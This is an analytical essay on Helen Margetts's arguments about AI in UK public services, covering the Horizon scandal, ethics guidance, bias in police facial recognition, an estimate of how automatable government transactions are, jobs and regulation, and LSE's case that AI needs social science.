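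She would extend it to older systems that don't use AI. The best-known failure is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It wrongly recorded cash shortfalls in branches, and the Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran those branches pay the losses and prosecuted over 700 of them, according to The Conversation's *Post Office Horizon scandal*. A week after the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, Margetts (2021) pointed out in *The good, the bad and the scapegoat* that Horizon wasn't particularly complicated, and that officials had put blind faith in it.

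Margetts called such legacy systems an "accountability vacuum" because nobody feels responsible for them. In 2020, for example, the UK's Border Force was still using a 26-year-old system to check for suspects entering the country, and delays in updating it had cost £173 million.

Politicians can also use a computer to avoid blame. When schools closed in 2020 and pupils couldn't sit exams, a statistical method assigned lower grades to A-level students in disadvantaged areas. The prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm", although Margetts describes the method as rather prosaic and says experts had not overseen it. Under a public ethos, somebody would have been held accountable for choosing the method.

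### The programme's ethics guidance

The Public Policy Programme had started to put these values into practice before Margetts named them. Dorobantu told *Civil Service World* (Trendall, 2019) that departments increasingly brought the programme ethical questions as well as technical ones. In a council, the question of whether to build a tool at all usually went to the IT system's administrator, who was in no position to answer it.

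In 2019 the government published the programme's guidance on AI ethics and safety, which David Leslie wrote. It gives project teams a framework for applying ethical principles while they design, develop and deploy a system. According to The Alan Turing Institute, the programme expanded the guidance into eight modules with workbooks between 2021 and 2023. Each module takes its case studies from one sector, and civil servants work through the exercises in workshops.

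To prepare their guidance on explaining AI decisions, the programme and the Information Commissioner's Office ran citizens' juries, which bring together a cross-section of the public to discuss a question. One question was whether people would want an explanation of a computer's medical diagnosis even if requiring one made the diagnosis less accurate. Margetts later wrote that officials seemed more willing than firms to accept a less innovative model if they could explain it.

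There is little evidence on whether departments follow either document. Margetts wrote in 2022 that policy-makers were "starting to coalesce" around such frameworks, but she gave no figures. The closest evidence comes from the ICO's audits of how five police forces use facial recognition. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the auditors made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The audits covered data protection, not the Turing guidance, and a force can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. But a regulator did check the forces' practices, while the Turing guidance seems to rely mainly on training and goodwill.

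### Rules, patterns and "algorithmic governance"

A decision is harder to explain when nobody wrote the rule behind it. In an older benefits system, an official can tell an applicant that their claim failed because their savings were above the limit, and the applicant can check the limit and dispute the figure. If a machine-learning model flags the claim, the official may be able to say only that it resembles past fraudulent ones, which is difficult for the applicant to dispute.

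Margetts dislikes the phrase "algorithmic governance", which she thinks suits rule-based bureaucracy better than machine learning. She told Pearson that people who use it sound as if they have only just discovered digital government.

This isn't a very strong argument about terminology, because computer scientists would call a trained model an algorithm too. The distinction matters more for accountability, though Horizon shows that readable rules are not enough, because someone in government also needs the access and knowledge to read them. People had written Horizon's code and could in principle have found the bugs, yet the courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on the strength of its records.

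### Keeping expertise in government

Margetts blames outsourcing for the loss of that knowledge. From the 1990s, UK departments handed their computing to large contractors. A 2004 contract with the tax authority was initially worth £4.3 billion and was so complex that the winning company's share price fell on the news. Officials ended up knowing nothing about the systems they relied on.

AI makes this worse, she argues, because a government that outsources it loses control of key features. In 2020 critics faulted US Customs and Border Protection, which uses facial recognition on travellers, because it couldn't explain the failure rates of its scanning technology. The technology was proprietary, so the details belonged to the supplier. An agency in this position can't easily work out why the scanner fails, whether it fails more often for some groups, or how to fix it.

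But expertise alone would not have prevented the Post Office scandal. According to The Conversation, the contract gave Fujitsu a reason to fix bugs quickly rather than well, and the Post Office depended on the company so heavily that it put the relationship ahead of the sub-postmasters. More programmers at the Post Office would have helped only if managers had been willing to hear bad news from them.

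Some evidence suggests that governments can build their own AI. A 2020 study of US federal agencies found that 45% of those examined had experimented with AI, and that agencies had built over half of the applications in-house. But it also found that many of these tools were less sophisticated than the private sector's. Pay is an obstacle, as Margetts and Dorobantu acknowledged. Dorobantu told Trendall that a government which sees AI as a way to save money won't invest enough to make it work. Margetts made a similar complaint about the Labour government elected in 2024. She praised its central digital unit but told Pearson that the focus was always on productivity gains, not on what government had to invest.

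In 2019 Margetts and Dorobantu suggested that governments could also get expertise from independent academics, whom they considered better placed to help than the big technology companies. They were describing their own programme, and its apparent end suggests that a department can't count on academic help lasting either.

Speed is another argument for buying. A police force that wrote its own face-matching software would probably wait longer for a worse product. Since only a few companies make the most capable general AI models, a department would still depend on them even if it hired more engineers. Margetts pointed out that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the company doesn't really understand how ChatGPT works. She also warned that responsibility gets spread along the supply chain. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the fault could lie with the company that built it,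 the one that deployed it or the one that made the underlying language model.

The strongest case is for expertise in testing and buying AI systems. A department needs people who can set requirements, measure errors for different groups and reject a system, as well as contracts that give them the access they need to test it. Building in-house looks more realistic for smaller models that use the government's own data, such as forecasts of demand for school places.

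### Could AI make government fairer than officials?

Margetts and Dorobantu ended their *Nature* comment with their boldest claim, that a data-driven government might be "more fair, transparent and responsive" than human officials. The argument has four steps:

1. The records of past decisions contain bias.
2. Data and models make that bias visible.
3. People can correct bias once they can see it.
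4. Governments will choose to correct it.

The claim about past records is the easiest to accept because researchers had found systematic bias in judges' decisions long before courts used AI. A model that learns from those decisions is likely to repeat that bias.

Bias can be detected only if someone has recorded the relevant facts, and UK courts have tended not to record the ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation of the people who use them. The Ministry of Justice promised in January 2019 to collect more of this data. Margetts told Trendall that data was making bias explicit for the first time, for example in who is sentenced or suspected. But where the data exists, a simple comparison of sentences by ethnicity could reveal the same bias without machine learning. Public bodies don't always check for bias, either. Journalists exposed the racial disparity in COMPAS, the American reoffending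 score.

Margetts was more cautious about correction, saying only that officials "might be able to" adjust a decision process they can now inspect. A recent case in Essex gives this some support. In one evaluation, Corsight's facial-recognition software correctly identified 94% of Black men but 86% of white men at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. At those rates, a Black man on a watchlist is more likely to be identified than a white man on the same list. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. The force's last listed deployment was in August 2025, and it was still not using the system when the ICO audited it that November.

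An advantage of Margetts's approach is that a police force can switch off software much more easily than it can change how thousands of officers judge faces in a crowd. But switching the software off doesn't correct it. Lowering the threshold would find more of the wanted white men, but it would also produce more false alerts, and changing the software wouldn't change who is on the watchlist. Margetts has also suggested combining models designed for the needs of different social groups. She cited her own paper with MacArthur and Dorobantu, which offered this as a proposal rather than a result.

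The evidence on whether governments will act is mixed. Essex stopped, and the audited forces accepted the regulator's advice. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people, and the Met promised to keep the matter under review but kept expanding its use of the technology. In February 2026 Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called for an immediate pause because the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). The Met did not pause its use. Police facial recognition also gets unusually close scrutiny from a regulator, campaigners and the courts. A department would probably be under much less pressure to fix a fraud model that few outsiders had heard of.

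Margetts and Dorobantu's claim also compares AI systems with officials, so a system could have some bias and still be fairer than the officials it replaces or assists. Few studies measure bias in both. The Pittsburgh child-protection research is among the closest to doing so. Staff there treated Black children more fairly with the tool than without it, but more than two-thirds of the racial gap in decisions to investigate remained.

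## Generative AI, automated paperwork and the case for social science

Margetts's 2019 and 2022 arguments for AI in government were mostly about better and fairer decisions. Productivity became more prominent when generative AI arrived. This kind of AI, which includes large language models, produces text, images or code. Many people in government hoped it would take over repetitive paperwork and give skilled staff more time. In March 2024 the Public Policy Programme published an estimate of how much of this paperwork AI could help automate.

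### Counting the government's transactions

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub, Hashem and six colleagues, including Margetts and Jonathan Bright, tried to count the transactions that people and businesses have with UK central government each year. They defined a transaction as an exchange of information, money, permission or goods that leaves a digital record, such as a licence application. There was no official list of services, so they used one that civil servants maintain themselves, which gave them 377 services run by 57 organisations.

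The government had published transaction numbers on a public website only until 2017, and the researchers found a recorded figure for just 118 of the services. They estimated the rest with a model based on the type of service and visits to its web page. The model fitted reasonably well (R² = 0.81), and they suggested that departments could use web visits instead of detailed counts.

The total came to about 965 million transactions a year. Over 600 million of these were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, partly because number-plate cameras and insurers make so many of them. The median service handled only about 44,000.

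The researchers concentrated on services that require a decision by an official or a system, such as whether to issue a passport, rather than those that don't, such as vehicle-tax checks. They identified 201 of these decision-based services, which together handled 143 million transactions a year, about 15% of the total.

Only 99 million of the 965 million transactions came from the model, so Straub and colleagues concluded that its errors would not affect the overall results much. That is true of the total, which consists mostly of vehicle-tax checks. But modelled figures could make up a much larger share of the 143 million, on which the headline estimate depends.

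The count also excludes councils, the police and the health service, and it covers only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the later paperwork on almost 1.4 million existing claims.

### How the researchers scored each service

The researchers borrowed their method from labour economics, where economists often judge whether a computer could do a job by splitting it into tasks and counting the routine ones. Routine tasks are repetitive and follow rules, while non-routine tasks involve judgement, creativity or dealing with people.

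At least one author looked at each service's web page, read the guidance and followed the steps an applicant would take. From this they worked out what the government would have to do, and chose matching tasks from a list of 193 in an international classification of occupations. A service had about seven tasks on average. The most common included checking that information was accurate and filing documents.

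They then calculated an automatability index for each service by subtracting the non-routine share of its tasks from the routine share. This gives a number between −1 and 1, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled index equals the share of tasks that are routine, so a service with six routine tasks out of eight scores 0.75. Following earlier research, they treated any service that scored at least 0.75 as highly automatable.

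By this measure, 149 of the 201 services were highly automatable, and 66 of those involved only routine tasks. The 149 included all 20 services run by the two driving agencies. Appeals against visa and immigration decisions were among the least automatable, and benefits and childcare also scored relatively low.

Only one service scored below 0.5. Government paperwork may be that routine, but the method could also have pushed the scores up. A web page for applicants shows which forms and documents the government wants, while the judgement officials use in doubtful cases is much harder to see from outside. Straub and colleagues did not work with the staff who run the services, and acknowledged that they might not have matched the tasks perfectly.

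### The estimate of 1,200 working years

The services that passed the threshold handled 84% of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million. If AI saved one minute on each, it would save about 2 million hours a year. A full-time employee in the UK works roughly 1,690 hours a year (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks), so that equals about 1,200 years of work. The paper's abstract seems to apply the one-minute saving to all 143 million transactions, but that would give about 1,400 years.

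The estimate of 1,200 working years depends entirely on the assumption, chosen for illustration, that AI saves one minute per transaction. Saving ten minutes would free 12,000 working years, but no time would be freed if officials spent the saved minute checking the AI's work. Straub and colleagues call the opportunity "huge", but AI would have to save much more than a minute per transaction to justify that word, since 1,200 working years is only about 0.4% of the time of the roughly 280,000 civil servants who deliver services.

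Three weaknesses in the index make it hard to say whether it could:

- The researchers didn't measure how much of the work computers already do. A driver who renews a licence online may already be dealing mainly with software, so the driving agencies' high scores could partly reflect past automation.
- They gave every task equal weight because they had no data on how long each one takes. If the six routine tasks in the example above take a minute each and the other two take half an hour each, the service still scores 0.75, but routine tasks account for only 9% of the time.
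- A routine task is not necessarily one that AI does well. Nobody ran an AI system on any of the 201 services for this study, so it provides no error rates.

The index may not measure the potential of AI in particular, either. It is based on a 2003 model by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who considered routine tasks easy to computerise because programmers can write explicit rules for them. A department could automate such tasks with ordinary rule-based software, which would also make decisions easier to explain to the people affected.

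Generative AI can do some of the work that those rules can't capture, so the researchers examined 20 high-volume services that had fallen below the threshold. They graded how much generative AI could help with work such as managing cases and answering requests. They rated 14 "medium" and only one, the register of landlords' exemptions from energy-efficiency rules, "high". These grades date from early 2024 and are probably too low now, since the models have improved so much. But they are still judgements about potential, and they don't distinguish between helping an official and replacing one.

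The most useful practical finding may be that many of the services had not existed a few years earlier, because Brexit, the pandemic and the change to Universal Credit had created new ones or altered old ones. Straub and colleagues therefore advised the government to automate general procedures, such as verifying a document, that would outlast any particular service.

Experience in business suggests that large savings can be slow to appear. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The survey covers firms and relies on executives' impressions, so it doesn't measure how much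 time a passport office would save, but it is a reason not to treat potential savings as actual ones.

### A plan for public services after the 2024 election

Labour came to power in July 2024 with public services in poor condition and little money to spend on them. Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright offered the new government a roadmap in their *Political Quarterly* article, *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that digital government in the UK had fallen short of its potential for 25 years, but that data-intensive technologies, including AI, could succeed where earlier ones had faltered. They wanted a more productive and more equitable public sector, and thought it would have to change how it was organised to achieve this.

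Organisation is essential to the argument because many of the failures Margetts has described, such as Horizon and the Border Force's ageing computers, had a lot to do with contracts, neglect and managers who didn't understand their own systems. A department with the same problems could waste AI too.

The authors presented technology as a way to revive services without major increases in public spending, but a year later Margetts complained that the discussion of productivity gains neglected investment. Both can be true if a fairly small investment produces large savings later. The transactions study doesn't show that this will happen, because it doesn't estimate the cost of building, checking or maintaining the systems.

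### Jobs, unequal access and regulation

Margetts expects AI to take over parts of jobs before it takes over whole ones. In the September 2025 interview with Pearson, she accepted that it could lead to job losses but thought these would usually take much longer. Her main example was the National Health Service, where doctors and nurses spend much of their time on paperwork they didn't train for. Because the service employs so many people, freeing even a small part of each person's time would be valuable.

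This is convincing for doctors, who have plenty of patients to see when they have less paperwork, but less reassuring for clerks whose job is the paperwork. If AI takes over a quarter of the work of 20 clerks, 15 can do what remains, and a department under pressure to save money may not keep the other five. Margetts recognised part of this problem, saying that people with lower incomes and skills were less likely to get training for other work.

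It is too early to say how large the losses will be. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. In January 2026 the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded that existing evidence left many of the most important policy questions open.

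Margetts also worries about unequal access to the models. She told Pearson that people with digital skills, a good connection and enough money for the best versions tend to see AI as an opportunity, whereas people on low incomes or with poor digital access are more likely to view every use of it negatively. She wanted governments to keep the second group in mind when they build AI into public services.

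She didn't say what this would involve, and access and distrust probably need different remedies. An institution can pay for access. The Korea Times reported, for example, that all LSE students can use Anthropic's Claude under an agreement. A free subscription would do little for someone who distrusts AI because they fear it will wrongly stop their benefits. They may care more about reaching a human official who can correct a mistake.

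Margetts favours combining the British and European approaches to regulating AI. The UK has nearly 100 regulators, each dealing with AI in its own sector, while the European Union has a single AI Act. She described AI as both "horizontal", because it affects every part of society, and "vertical", because its effects differ between sectors.

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a school all use the same language model. A financial regulator knows what a fair lending decision looks like and a health regulator knows what a safe diagnosis looks like, so each has expertise that a central body would lack. But a fault in the model could affect all three organisations, and no sector regulator would be responsible for the model. Margetts didn't say which body should be responsible for it, or what should happen if the central rules conflict with a sector's own. These are probably the hardest questions for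 a combined system.

### Why AI needs social science

Margetts's move to LSE came with a broader argument about who should shape AI. Dorobantu and Margetts (2025), in *Why AI needs social science*, made it in a post for the university's politics blog that September. LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), an event at which both of them spoke in November, covered similar ground. Taken together, the argument goes roughly like this:

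1. AI depends on people. The most sophisticated models learn from trillions of tokens, small pieces of data that record human communication and behaviour.
2. AI also changes people's lives, including how they work and learn and how their institutions function.
3. Social science is the study of people and the ways they organise themselves, so it should shape AI alongside computer science.
4. AI can in turn transform social science, as it has the natural sciences.

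The strongest reason to involve social scientists is to study how AI affects people. Computer scientists can measure whether a child-protection score predicts removals from home, for example, but it took a randomised trial in Colorado to find out whether children were better off when staff could see the score. That trial depended on knowing how to study people and the agencies they work in.

It is less obvious that social scientists can improve the models themselves. Developers may not need a theory of conversation to train a model on human conversations, just as they can train a chess program on human games without a theory of chess players. Social scientists would have to show that their knowledge leads to a better design. They may have the most to offer when developers must decide how a system should handle conflicts between people's interests, because more data alone won't settle that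 question.

The claim about research tools looks plausible, and the transactions study suggests one use for them. Its researchers labelled the tasks of 201 services by hand. Researchers could now repeat the labelling with several language models and see where the labels differ, though they would still need officials to say which labels were right.

Like Margetts, Nelson (2026) argues in *Field Theory* that social scientists should theorise about, study and use AI, but warns that it may "upend" social research as well as transform it. Larry Kramer, LSE's president, goes much further than Margetts, telling The Korea Times that "all of the important issues and challenges around AI are social science problems." This is an overstatement, and Kramer has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The Met's facial recognition produces far fewer false alerts than it did in 2017 largely because the software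 improved, which social science could not have achieved.

### The LSE forum on AI and work

LSE is pursuing the argument through the *Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences*, an annual conference that Dorobantu and Margetts lead, with a different theme each year. The first, on AI and labour markets, took place on 16 and 17 September 2026. Over 50 speakers were due to take part, from governments, international organisations, businesses, universities and trade unions.

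To coincide with the forum, LSE published two State of AI and Society reports, *AI's Quantitative Impacts on Labour Markets* and *AI's Impacts on the Quality of Work*, which Margetts and Dorobantu wrote with colleagues. The second covers how AI affects the jobs that remain. The series is meant to bring together what researchers do and don't know about AI's effects. According to the programme in LSE's *Global Forum 2026*, the session on quantitative impacts covered which kinds of work AI could automate, what new work might appear and what might happen to total employment.

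Studying the quality of work separately is useful because an estimate of hours saved can't measure it. If AI handles every simple application, for example, an official may spend the whole day on disputes and distressing cases. The estimated time saved would be the same whether the official found the job more interesting or more exhausting.

The second day was about what governments and workers could do. Speakers discussed training, welfare, taxation, regulation and the role of trade unions. Another session compared how Spain, South Korea and Chile were building the expertise to respond, which Margetts has long said governments lack. Fifteen organisations also announced research projects, datasets, collaborations or funding.

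Most of this work examines what AI does to society. Much less of the programme was about using social science to change how companies design their models, although LSE says in *About the DSI* that it wants to put the social sciences "at the heart of AI development". The institute meant to do this is due to open in 2027.

Influencing design will probably require closer contact with AI companies, which puts researchers' independence at risk. Farrell (2026) warned in *How should social science think about AI?* that AI laboratories increasingly shape academic research. Besides its Google.org money, LSE has agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft and was discussing another with Google DeepMind. These ties don't show that any company has influenced LSE's findings, but researchers who depend on companies for money, data or models may find it harder to publish unwelcome results. The Public Policy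 Programme avoided some of that risk by taking only public funds.

### Hype, utopia and dystopia

Margetts has said little about the most dramatic predictions for AI. When Pearson asked what Alan Turing would have made of the current period, she said he would be pleased by the interest in what digital technology could do for the world, but might also see "a lot of hype". She thought he would find that the "wilder discussions of AI utopia and dystopia" only confused matters. Turing had built a technology to crack the Enigma code, and she supposed he would like to see more AI aimed at similarly explicit problems, perhaps including inequity.

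Margetts was imagining Turing's view, though she seemed to share it. She did not mention superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything), so it would be wrong to quote the interview as a dismissal of it. Her LSE statement of June 2026, on designing and governing AI to serve society, does not mention it either.

The discussion changed a great deal within a year of the interview. In September 2026 Farrell described media coverage of AI as "febrile" after revelations about security problems with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and an Anthropic employee's resignation over existential risk. He also described how OpenAI had used millions of dollars' worth of computing power to overtake an outside mathematician's work on a major problem in a few days.

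These events make it harder to dismiss concern about losing control of AI as a distraction from practical work, though they don't prove the most extreme predictions right. Control is also a practical matter for governments. Margetts has long argued that officials need to understand the systems they rely on, which becomes harder and more important when those systems can act without their input.
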